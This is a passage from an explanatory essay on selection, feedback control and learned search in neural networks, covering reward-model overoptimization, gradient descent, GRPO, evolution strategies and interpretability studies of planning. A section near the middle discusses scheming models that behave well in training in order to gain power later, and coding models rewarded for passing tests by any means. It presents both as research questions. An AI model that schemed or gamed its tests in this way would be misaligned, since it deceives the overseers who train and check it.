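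The decline can be large on real tasks. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a reward model to choose among answers from a 3-billion-parameter language model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 draws. On BigBench-Hard, a harder set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

Their remedy resembles the one Boney and colleagues used for robot planners. The researchers trained a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal activity. When the prediction was poor, they took the answer to be unusual and lowered its score. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K was still 81.1% at 512 draws. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy was 11.0% with the penalty and 22.1% when they ignored the reward model and picked the most typical answer. The reward model's scores reduced accuracy there, and the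 penalty only partly offset the loss.

In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the amount of training data limits how much selection can help. With a proxy trained on M comparisons, the gain is at most about √(2 ln M) standard deviations, however strongly one selects. The useful divergence therefore grows with ln M, so the useful number of draws grows roughly in proportion to M.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 draws per prompt. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score rose almost exactly in line with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, a curve in ln M fitted nearly as well, and slightly better when the training labels contained noise. So the results strongly support slow, logarithmic growth, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. The results were similar when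 they replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the same answers that imitates ideal reinforcement learning. They didn't train a model with reinforcement learning, so the test can't explain why Gao and colleagues found two different curves.

### Whether feedback fails in the same way

Manheim and Garrabrant had earlier divided Goodhart effects into four types. In regressional failures, selection favours noise in the proxy, as in the example with normal errors. In extremal failures, selection reaches unusual cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. In causal failures, an intervention breaks the connection between the proxy and the goal. In adversarial failures, another agent exploits the proxy. Gao and colleagues attributed the eventual fall of their gold scores mainly to extremal failures.

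Manheim argued in 2019 that regressional and extremal failures are especially dangerous for selection, while causal failures matter more for control. Engineers testing a rocket design can usually discard it and start again. But a rocket in flight changes its own situation with every action, and if this makes its model wrong, it cannot start again. He noted that selection can also fail causally, as when test launches leave so much debris in orbit that later tests collide with it.

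Demski went further and tentatively suggested applying Goodhart's law only to selection, except perhaps in causal cases. A selection process can read a score but not the true value. An observer infers a controller's goal from its behavior, so there may be no separate proxy to compare with that goal. He could not see why a controller would contain an explicit objective unless it was also planning. He soon retreated from the suggestion and said only that the law is more complicated to apply to controllers.

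The heater shows why he was right to retreat. It stores a target of 20 degrees and does no planning, but if its thermometer reads too high, it holds the reading at 20 while the room stays too cold. Similarly, if every sensor in the ten-dimensional task reads 2 too high, the controller holds the point near −2 in each dimension, and its success rate falls from 97% to 18%.

Selection favors candidates whose scores are too high, so in best-of-n with normally distributed errors, the average error in the winner's score keeps growing with the number of draws. Feedback does not amplify measurement error in this way. A thermometer that reads 1 degree too high never makes the room more than 1 degree too cold, however high the loop gain.

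A controller with an accurate sensor can still have causal failures. If the heater is directly below the thermometer, warm air reaches the thermometer before it reaches the rest of the room. The reading is correct for that spot, but the heater has made the spot unrepresentative of the room. A higher gain only brings the reading closer to 20 degrees while the rest of the room stays cold.

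## Whether gradient descent selects models or steers one

Gao and colleagues raised their scores both by keeping the best of many answers and by training the model with reinforcement learning. The first method is plainly selection. The second changes a network's weights by gradient descent, as nearly all neural-network training does, and people disagree about whether that is selection too.

### One update

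Training starts from random weights. Each update of stochastic gradient descent changes all the weights slightly to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the network does on a small batch of training examples. Suppose a network has only two weights, 0.5 and −0.2, and the slopes of the loss with respect to them are 3 and −1. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become 0.47 and −0.19, and the loss on that batch falls by about 0.1.

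Each update overwrites the old weights, so only one network exists at a time, even after millions of steps. The program doesn't build a second network with weights of 0.53 and −0.21 for comparison. It also doesn't test the new network before keeping it, so an update that raises the loss on the full data stays in place. Gradient descent therefore lacks both the variations and the test for sorting them that Campbell's pattern requires.

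Raymond Douglas nevertheless lists gradient descent as selective in *Optimisation*, which readers debated in the comments. One objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection and no real competition. Another replied that gradient descent and natural selection are the same "with a squint", since both make small changes in a huge space of designs with little or no foresight. On this view, one can imagine all the possible small steps competing, with the slope determining which one wins.

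The program calculates its step from a formula, as the shower controller does, and never compares it with other steps. The same step would win the imagined competition, because among small steps of the same length, the one directly against the slope lowers the loss most. In the example, a step of the same length in the first weight alone would lower the loss by 0.095 instead of 0.1.

A further comment mentioned the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection:

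rate of change of a variant's share = share × (its fitness − average fitness)

Suppose 10% of a bacterial population has a fitness of 2 and the rest a fitness of 1. The average is 1.1, so the fitter variant has an advantage of 0.9 over the average, and its share grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With fixed fitnesses, the population follows the steepest path toward higher average fitness if we measure distance so that rare variants change slowly. At a share of 0.1%, the fitter variant would grow about 90 times more slowly, and at zero it would never appear.

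This shows that selection can follow a gradient, but not that every process that follows a gradient is selection. The equation describes how the shares of many variants in a population change, while training changes the weights of one network. One commenter suggested that the variants are circuits that exist by chance in the network's random starting weights, and that gradient descent selects among them. The commenter thought this would explain why most weights are zero after training. Someone replied that, as far as they knew, most weights are not zero. That is correct for an ordinary trained network, though engineers can often remove many of its weights without much harm.

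Demski counted gradient descent as selection, but if selection means comparing candidates, gradient descent doesn't qualify, because it steers a single network. It still resembles selection in that bad intermediate versions of the network do no damage and only the final version matters.

### Drawing networks at random

Gradient descent could still produce the same kind of network that selection would. Researchers have tested this by replacing it with real selection.

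*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on why trained networks usually do well on new examples. A large network has more weights than it needs to fit its training data, so many settings of the weights fit that data perfectly but do badly on new examples. Gradient descent may steer toward settings that also do well on new examples, or those settings may fill so much of the space that almost any method of fitting the data would land on one. The paper calls the second explanation the volume hypothesis.

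They tested it by "guess and check". They drew every weight of a small image classifier at random between −1 and 1, checked whether the network classified all its training images correctly, and drew again if it didn't. The network had more than 10,000 weights but only 2 to 32 training images from two classes. Larger sets would take too long, since guessing each image's class by coin toss gets all 16 images right once in 65,536 tries and all 32 right once in 4.3 billion.

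The networks found by guessing did about as well on 10,000 test examples as networks trained by gradient descent. Fitting the training images didn't guarantee this, because the same kind of network could fit them and still misclassify all 10,000 test examples. But Chiang and colleagues rescaled the networks' weights and compared only networks with similar losses. They acknowledged that gradient descent would do much better without this restriction, because guessing mostly found networks with higher losses.

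Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem, which is that starting weights between −1 and 1 are too large for gradient descent. As soon as a network with these starting weights classifies every training image correctly, its loss is so low that the slopes almost vanish and training practically stops. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks per method and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% on test images and guessing 82.8%. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guessing did not improve. Wider networks improved the results of gradient descent but not of guessing. Deeper networks made both worse, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture.

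In an earlier study, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained far more networks, typically between 10,000 and a million per experiment, and counted how often training led to each possible labelling of a set of test examples. Instead of drawing networks at random, they used a theory of very wide networks to estimate how often random networks that fit the training data would give the same labelling. The two probabilities agreed well for several architectures and variants of gradient descent. The agreement is impressive because the estimates for different labellings varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, but agreement on that scale leaves room for differences that matter in practice. Mingard and colleagues themselves found smaller effects of the optimizer and the batch size.

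The evidence from proofs is also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified problem in which a network has to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements. It proves that guess and check becomes no better than drawing one network and ignoring the data as certain types of network grow wider, but becomes perfect as purely linear networks grow deeper. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent did well at every width and depth.

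*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gives a more favourable result for guessing. It proves that a random network that fits the data will probably do well on new examples if a much smaller network could have produced the data and there are enough training examples. The small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, and together these take up far more of the space than the networks that fit the data but generalize poorly. Suppose the small network is 10 units wide and 3 layers deep, and the large one is 1,000 wide and 10 deep. The large network has about 10 million weights, but the number of examples needed grows only with the product of the two widths and two depths, which is 300,000 here, apart from constants and logarithms. Because this number grows with the width of the large network, the proof is compatible with the failure of very wide networks in the table problem.

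*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) calls the recent experiments "seemingly contradictory". Their results are easier to reconcile if the architecture makes good networks common and gradient descent finds better ones than a random draw would, with the size of the improvement depending on the network's width and starting weights.

### Random changes to a trained language model

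Guessing works on much larger networks if it starts from a trained model. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola made up to 5,000 copies of a language model, added random noise to each copy's weights, and kept the 50 copies that scored best on a small set of problems. They then had those 50 vote on the answers to new problems. For models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation. They concluded that a "thicket" of specialists surrounds the weights of large pretrained models, whereas improvements are very rare around the weights of small or untrained ones.

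The selection is real, but the gains may not come from specialists in the space of weights. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and gave each candidate a fixed random preference for some words and word fragments over others. This raised one model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 63.3% to 81.3%, while adding noise to the weights reached 74.7% with the same number of candidates. Voting among ordinary sampled answers, without selection, reached 77.7%. Selection mattered more on weaker models because it removed unreliable candidates.

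*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested how well models selected for high scores keep their advantage. For each of 18 models, the researchers made 300 noisy copies at several noise levels and kept the 20 that scored best on one set of school mathematics problems. On average, only a fifth of those 20 also beat the original model on other problems. Like best-of-n with a noisy score, the procedure often picks candidates that were just lucky.

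### A group of four answers

Reinforcement learning combines a comparison of candidates with a gradient step. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models, the model answers the same question several times and a program scores each answer. The advantage of an answer measures how much better it did than the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

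Suppose a model answers a mathematics question four times and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. For each answer, the program calculates which change in the weights would make that answer more probable. It multiplies each change by the answer's advantage, averages the four results and uses that average to update the weights once. The right answers become more probable and the wrong ones less so. GRPO also limits how much the probabilities can change before the model produces new answers.

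In GRPO, the candidates are the answers rather than the model. Best-of-4 would output one of the right answers and leave the model unchanged, whereas GRPO discards all four answers and changes the model. Answers that score better than average become more common, as in the replicator equation. But all answers depend on the same weights, so a step that makes one answer more probable also changes how the model answers other questions.

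The model learns nothing from a group of sampled answers if they all receive the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. If a model answers correctly once in 1,000 tries and only correct answers earn a reward, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a correct answer, so the model has almost nothing to learn from, however good the answers it didn't sample would be.

### Evolution strategies

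Evolution strategies move the comparison from answers to whole models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, made 30 copies of a language model in each round, added different random noise to each copy's weights and scored the copies on a task. They then updated the original:

new weights = old weights + α × average of (normalized score × noise)

If one copy has 0.3 added to a weight and a normalized score of +1, while another has 0.1 subtracted and a score of −1, the average of change times score is (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. The weight moves toward the better copy and away from the worse one. The method tests a pool of candidates but keeps none of them. It uses their scores to estimate which way is uphill, much as Minsky's hill-climber did.

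One task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target value. The accuracy of a model with 3 billion weights rose from 10.0% to 60.5% with evolution strategies, but to at most 32.5% with reinforcement learning. The smallest model started at 0.1%, and at that rate groups of answers rarely contain a success. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy to at most 0.5%, while evolution strategies raised it to 14.4%.

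On another task, which rewarded short answers, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless a strong enough penalty kept them close to the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies never did so in those tests, even without a penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because evolution strategies raise the average score of many models with slightly different weights. A trick that works only at one exact setting of the weights would hardly improve that average. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

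Two training methods can also produce very different models with similar scores. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn, either with evolution strategies, for 100 rounds per task, or with GRPO.

| | Before training | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Countdown, trained on that task alone | 20.5% | 75.1% | 74.5% |
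| Distance the weights moved over four tasks | – | 173 | 1.84 |
| Share of weights almost unchanged after four tasks | – | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| General knowledge test after four tasks | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Instruction-following test after four tasks | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

Most of the movement under evolution strategies is noise. With 30 copies and billions of weights, the scores provide little information about most individual weights, which therefore drift at random. Hoy and colleagues derived a formula for how far such a random walk moves the weights. With their step size of 0.00075, the formula gives a distance of √(0.00075² × 4 billion × 100 ÷ 30), or about 87, after one task and twice that after four. The measured distances were 87 and 173.

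The drift seems harmless on the training task, since mixtures of the two trained models' weights also worked well. But it can affect other abilities. Evolution strategies changed the model's outputs on other tasks about twice as much as GRPO did, relative to the change on the training task, though this varied widely between runs.

### Where whole models compete

Developers do select models when they choose among training runs. They usually try several values for the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the step size that training doesn't adjust, and keep the run that scores best. Qiu and colleagues did this with a small grid of settings for each reinforcement-learning experiment. Developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may use the one that does best on separate problems instead of the last one.

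These pools are tiny compared with the number of updates in a run. Picking the best of 16 runs is about 4 bits of selection. The choice can still matter, because developers can judge a finished model on things the loss doesn't measure. If they discard every run that fails a safety test, for example, the model they keep either lacks the fault or has it in a form the test misses.

### Counting models or following the path

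The dispute over selection affects predictions about what goals a trained model will have. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether a model might be a "schemer", one that behaves well in training only to gain power later. One argument that it might be is based on counting goals. Many long-term goals would give a model a reason to score well in training, because a high score would help it pursue the goal afterwards. Far fewer goals lead to high scores for the reasons the developers intended. If training is like drawing at random from all the models that score well, the result is more likely to be a schemer.

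Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning predicts neural networks will fail on new examples. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more get new examples wrong than right, yet trained networks usually generalize. Mingard and colleagues' estimates support this objection to counting every possibility equally, since some labellings were vastly more probable than others. An argument that counted each goal in proportion to its volume in the space of weights would avoid the objection, but nobody knows how to measure that volume.

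Even a correct volume would only roughly indicate which model training produces. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, gradient descent and random drawing gave test accuracies 13 points apart. Reinforcement learning also starts from a pretrained model, and GRPO left nearly nine tenths of the weights almost unchanged. The result must therefore depend heavily on the pretrained model, whereas a random draw from all high-scoring models would not.

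Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) focuses on this path. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If a model solves a problem by working carefully, the update strengthens careful working, and it strengthens a desire for reward only if that desire helped produce the answer. As *Optimisation* summarizes the idea, training can make a model take actions that earn high reward without making it want reward.

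The behavioral selection model, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, applies selection to patterns of thought within a single model. A pattern gains influence when it causes behaviour that training reinforces, so one can predict a model's motivations by asking which ones would lead to such behaviour. Suppose a coding model receives a reward whenever its program passes some tests. If trying to write correct programs earns 0.5 on average and trying to pass the tests by any means earns 1, the second pattern should spread, like the fitter bacteria.

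The prediction also depends on which patterns are present at the start. If the test-passing pattern produces one answer in a million and training samples 100,000 answers, there is only about a 10% chance that it will appear and earn a reward. Different motivations can also earn the same reward. A model might want reward itself, want reward as a means to later power, or have a mixture of narrower habits that happen to score well. If these all lead to the same behaviour in training, reinforcement can't favour one over another, and the outcome depends on what pretraining left in the model and how easily further training can build what is missing.

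## What trained networks compute: search or learned reaction

A network that produces good actions may find them by comparing options, or it may have learned reactions that suit the situations it meets. Its behaviour often looks the same either way, as it did with the two shower controllers before the tap changed. To find out which it is doing, researchers measure the activity inside the network and alter that activity to see what happens.

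### Solving a problem now or relying on past solutions

Beren Millidge named the two alternatives direct and amortized optimization in *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* (2022). A direct optimizer works out an answer for the situation it is in, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of moves. An amortized optimizer uses many problems and their solutions to learn a function, then solves each new problem by evaluating that function once. One reader gave best-of-n sampling with a reward model as an example of direct optimization, and reinforcement learning on the same reward model as its amortized counterpart.

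With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer finds the best answer, but an amortized optimizer only matches the solutions in its training data more closely. For example, a chess network trained on the games of average players would get better at imitating an average player. Many systems, including AlphaZero, combine the two kinds of optimization. Millidge thinks people also combine them, reacting automatically in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and important.

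Training a network is amortized optimization, but the function it learns might itself search every time it runs, which would make the network a mesa-optimizer. A commenter on *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a later summary of the essay, said that a direct optimizer sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer. Whether a network searches matters because a search needs an objective to score its options. Evan Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a main purpose of his paper was to separate this learned objective from the loss used in training.

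Millidge doubted that ordinary networks have much capacity for powerful search, because a network with a fixed number of layers and no loops can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces an output. He was unsure about this, and a reader replied that nobody knows what kind of architecture search requires.

### Why training might favour search

Hubinger and colleagues' main argument for expecting search is that it is compact. A table of the best route for every possible set of forty addresses would be too large to store, but a program that searches for the route takes a few dozen lines. They thought training tends to favour simpler solutions, so on a complicated task it might find a short search program instead of a long list of responses.

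*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* objects that this argument accounts for a program's length but not its running time. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so sorting them this way takes millions of shuffles on average. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer, so examining bad options leaves less for making a better first guess. The essay argues that gradient descent does not favour short programs nearly enough to make up for this.

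The essay allows that training could still produce feedback control, and that it might produce search in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. It adds that evolution might favour search more than gradient descent does, because a genome is small and has to describe the brain compactly.

John Wentworth objected in the comments that the essay defines search too narrowly. He uses "search" to mean any general method that takes in a problem and returns a solution. He argued that good methods spend little time listing actions, and that people solve hard problems mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies. The essay's author replied that someone who works this way might evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, which is not very search-like. The disagreement is partly about what "search" means. The rest depends on how strongly gradient descent favours compact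 programs and how much computation a search would take, and neither of them had measurements of these.

### A network that stops to think

The puzzle game Sokoban is close to the essay's exception. The player walks around walls on an 8-by-8 grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on this game in 2019. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries some of its internal activity from one step to the next, and it can repeat its computation several times before each move. They gave it no world model and no planning procedure, but it rivalled systems built for planning. It also solved more levels when they made it stand still at the start, which gave it more time to compute but no new information about the level.

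Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the experiment with a network of 1.29 million weights. Six idle steps at the start let it solve an extra 4.7% of levels, though the gain shrank slightly with up to 16 steps. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions, and it also helped on levels where putting a box on a target early gets in the way of the rest. On levels the network could solve only with the six idle steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them.

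The network also learned to give itself extra time to compute. It sometimes walked in a circle back to the same square without touching a box, even though every step carried a small penalty. Most of these circles began within the first five steps of a level, and making the network wait for six steps removed about 75% of them. Replacing a circle with an equally long wait left the network's moves unchanged for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. A similar network without memory almost never walked in circles.

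This is good evidence that the network uses time to improve its decisions, but it could be using a rule of thumb that needs several steps to spread information across the board, rather than a search. Taufeeque and colleagues said they could not rule this out.

### Reading a plan and changing it

They also distinguished searching for a plan, a sequence of actions that an agent intends to take, from merely having one. Someone who always drives to work by the same route has a plan each morning but doesn't compare routes.

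In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a network of the same type. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. For every square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction.

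Bush's own summary, *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, gives the probes scores above 0.8 for the agent's movements and 0.86 for the boxes, where 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the board, without the network's activity, scored 0.2 and 0.25. The probes had only 160 adjustable numbers each, so they could hardly have worked out the routes themselves. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually joined into paths from boxes to targets. The predicted paths became more accurate during five idle steps, in which the network repeated its computation 15 times.

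A probe can also detect information that the network never uses. To test for this, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. While the agent played, they added patterns to the network's activity. On squares along the short route, they added the pattern that the probe associated with "never". At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for stepping or pushing that way. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tested random patterns of similar strength.

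| Layer changed | Agent takes the long path: probe's patterns | Random patterns | Box takes the long path: probe's patterns | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied greatly between sets, with a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points for the agent's path. But at the third layer the probe's patterns did so much better than the random ones that the network's activity there must contain a plan that it follows. Bush and colleagues examined the network at 50 points early in its training. The better their probes could read its plans, the more additional levels it solved when given extra time to compute.

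In a harder test, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the network push boxes in arbitrary directions while it played ordinary levels, and succeeded 44% of the time. The network would not push a box against a wall if the box could then never reach a target. The success rate rose to 78% when they counted an attempt as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. When they forced a poor plan on the network for a few steps and then stopped, it usually found and followed a better one.

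### Whether the network compares plans

Bush and colleagues concluded that the network's method strongly resembles a bidirectional search, which works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until the two meet. They based this on their own reading of the arrow diagrams, and they call that part of their analysis qualitative. Paths grow from a box in some diagrams and from a target in others. In one diagram, the network first plans to push a box along a corridor, then switches to a longer route because the agent could not get around the box to push it the rest of the way. This looks like rejecting a bad plan, but the network could also be repairing its only plan without comparing it with another.

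Taufeeque and colleagues looked for evidence that the network compares plans, but could not detect several plans at the same time or any values for how good each one was. They called their evidence for a plan conclusive, but said the probes gave "very little evidence" of search.

Several of the same researchers later analyzed the network in more detail in *Interpreting learned search* (2025). They found parts of its activity that represent pushing a box in a particular direction from each square. The connections between these parts extend a path one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few squares, and another path can then grow. The strength of the activity determines which of two competing branches survives.

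This supports Bush and colleagues' reading and provides the comparison that was missing in 2024. But the network compares pieces of paths rather than complete plans, and it handles each box separately. The strength of a path works somewhat like a score, but the network has no separate, general formula for evaluating plans. It therefore performs a kind of selection but only loosely fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer.

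The architecture probably made this easier to learn. The network's activity is laid out as a grid that matches the board. Bush thinks this layout serves as an implicit world model because it lets the network represent future moves and predict where the boxes will go. His team also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but left open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

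### Strong chess in a single pass

A network can play chess very well without a program that builds a tree of moves. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network with 270 million weights on positions from 10 million games. The chess engine Stockfish had estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in these positions, and the network learned to predict these estimates. In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is about grandmaster level.

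The network is a good example of amortized optimization, since Stockfish did the searching beforehand. But the complete program still compares candidates, using the network to evaluate each legal move and playing the one with the highest estimate. "Without search" in the title means the program never examines the replies to a move. We also can't tell from the rating whether the network itself computes some of those replies while evaluating a move.

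Erik Jenner and colleagues examined this second possibility in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with its tree search switched off. In difficult puzzles, they replaced the network's activity on a single square with its activity from a slightly different position. The network's choice of move was unusually sensitive to changes on the square where a piece would land two turns later in the best line of play. In positions where the network's output favoured a single line, a probe also predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

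Leela's network therefore does more than match the current position to a move. A search, however, would have to follow several lines and compare them, not just look ahead along one. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz reported evidence that the network also considers alternative sequences and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position. The network has a fixed number of layers and no loops, so these results also suggest that some planning is possible within Millidge's constraint.

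### Plans that emerge all at once

Some networks plan without building paths one at a time. Neuroscientists have proposed such a circuit for the prefrontal cortex, the part of the brain most involved in planning. Each neuron represents a particular place a particular number of moves from now. Two neurons excite each other if one move leads from the first neuron's place to the second's, and inhibit each other if they represent different places at the same time.

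The circuit receives the animal's present location and the reward available at each place and time. At first its activity is spread over many possible futures. Neurons that represent steps on a rewarding path then strengthen each other and suppress the rest, until only one path remains active. Physicists and neuroscientists call this stable pattern of activity an attractor. The first step on the remaining path determines the animal's next action.

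The researchers also trained ordinary recurrent networks to collect rewards that varied across places and over time, and the networks learned much the same method. Their internal connections closely matched the map of the environment, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.72 for maps of other environments. When the researchers strongly stimulated one place on a second-best path, the whole plan switched to that path, including the parts they had not stimulated. Networks trained on simpler tasks, in which the goal stayed still or moved along a single path, did not reliably form such plans.

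The network resembles a feedback process whose activity keeps changing until every part of the plan is consistent with its neighbours. "Learned reaction" doesn't describe this well because the network works out a new plan for new rewards, and "search" doesn't either because it never completes two plans and compares their scores. Unlike a full comparison, this process can settle on a longer route to the goal when a shorter one is available. The researchers' hand-built version did so when they started it near the longer route.

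### Learning within an episode

A network can also appear to learn after its training has ended. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network on a long series of tasks, including slot-machine problems like the gambler's. In each new problem, the network had to find out which machine paid better. After training, they froze its weights and gave it new machines. It tried both at first and then mostly played the better one.

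The network learned during a game by using a memory of its earlier plays, stored in its activity. Reinforcement learning can adjust the weights only after the network has acted, so a network that has to adapt during a game must do so through its activity.

Some readers took such results as a sign that networks can develop internal optimizers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought they showed almost nothing about this, because any good policy depends on what it observes. A network playing the video game Pong moves the paddle based on where the ball is, and a network playing slot machines chooses a machine based on which ones have paid out. People call the second case a learning algorithm because researchers have studied slot-machine problems as learning problems.

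The simple rule of staying with a machine after a win and changing after a loss shows that he is right about what the behaviour implies. With two machines that pay 60% and 40% of the time, a player following this rule spends 60% of plays on the better one and wins 52% of the time, against 50% for random play. The rule adapts to new machines, but it only reacts to the last result. A network that kept a running estimate of each machine's payout rate and compared the two before each play would do better. Even that comparison would be a very small selection process, and it would not require predicting what follows from each choice.

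In a more elaborate example from Millidge, language models can learn to fit a straight line to examples in their prompt, possibly by running something like gradient descent inside the network. If so, they contain an optimizer in a broad sense, but one that follows a slope instead of comparing candidates.

### Planned words in language models

Language models write a word or part of a word at a time, but at least one can plan further ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, its activity already represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". It then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit".

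When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green". The early activity therefore affected both the last word and the words leading up to it, much as the added patterns changed the agent's route in Sokoban.

This is strong evidence of a plan, and the two rhymes suggest that the model may have chosen between candidates. But the experiment did not show that the model composed a line for each rhyme and compared the lines. It may instead have kept several likely endings active, as it does for every next word, until one became strong enough to guide the rest of the line.

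Other models may not plan even this much. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Jatin Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, on the same rhyming task. They counted the model as planning only if a future word was already represented in its activity and influenced the words before it. By this test, the model improvised its rhymes. On short programming problems it sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even from one word to the next in the same program. Training it to follow instructions refined its existing ability to plan.

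All these experiments concern what happens inside the network as it produces each word. A model that writes out several approaches before it answers can compare them in the text, whatever its network does internally.

### What theorems say about capable agents

One can also try to prove what any capable agent must contain, instead of examining one network at a time. Richens and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent can observe the whole state of its environment and does well enough at a wide range of goals that take several steps, one can recover a model of the environment from its choices. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces their requirement of competence at every goal with good performance on average, and extends the approach to agents that observe only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random.

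The proofs turn goals into bets. Imagine a faulty vending machine that delivers a drink 70% of the time. An agent has to press the button n times, but must first bet on whether at most k drinks will come out or more than k. The researcher repeats the question for every k from 0 to n and calculates

estimated probability = (number of "more than k" bets − ½) ÷ n

With ten presses, more than six drinks will come out 65% of the time, but more than seven only 38% of the time. An agent that always makes the better bet therefore chooses "more than" seven times, for k = 0 to 6. The estimate is 6.5 ÷ 10, or 0.65. With 100 presses, it is 0.695. With a single press, the bets show only whether the probability is above or below one half, so an agent could get them right while knowing very little about the machine.

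This avoids the main weakness of Conant and Ashby's theorem, under which a regulator that always does the same thing can count as a model. Nayebi also proves that agents sometimes need memory. Suppose two pasts lead to the same observation, but an event has a 90% chance after one and a 10% chance after the other. An agent that can't tell the pasts apart has to bet the same way after both. On average it wins half its bets, while an agent that remembers which past occurred wins nine in ten.

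The theorems apply only to agents that do well on many goals of this type, so they don't apply to a thermostat, which has one narrow job. In them, "world model" means any mechanism that is enough to determine the right predictions, whatever its form. For ten presses, the vending-machine agent could store the number 7 and bet "more than" whenever k is less than 7. That number contains information about the machine, but the agent does not imagine drinks coming out or compare plans.

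An agent that satisfies the theorems therefore has predictions that a search could use. Whether it searches depends on how it turns those predictions into actions, and two agents can make exactly the same bets even if only one of them searches.

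## Language-model agents: step-by-step reaction and search over alternatives

A language-model agent consists of a model and an ordinary program around it. The program gives the model text, carries out the actions the model writes, and returns the results. Because people wrote this program and the model often writes out its reasoning, some of an agent's search and feedback is much easier to observe than what happens inside a network.

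### The agent loop

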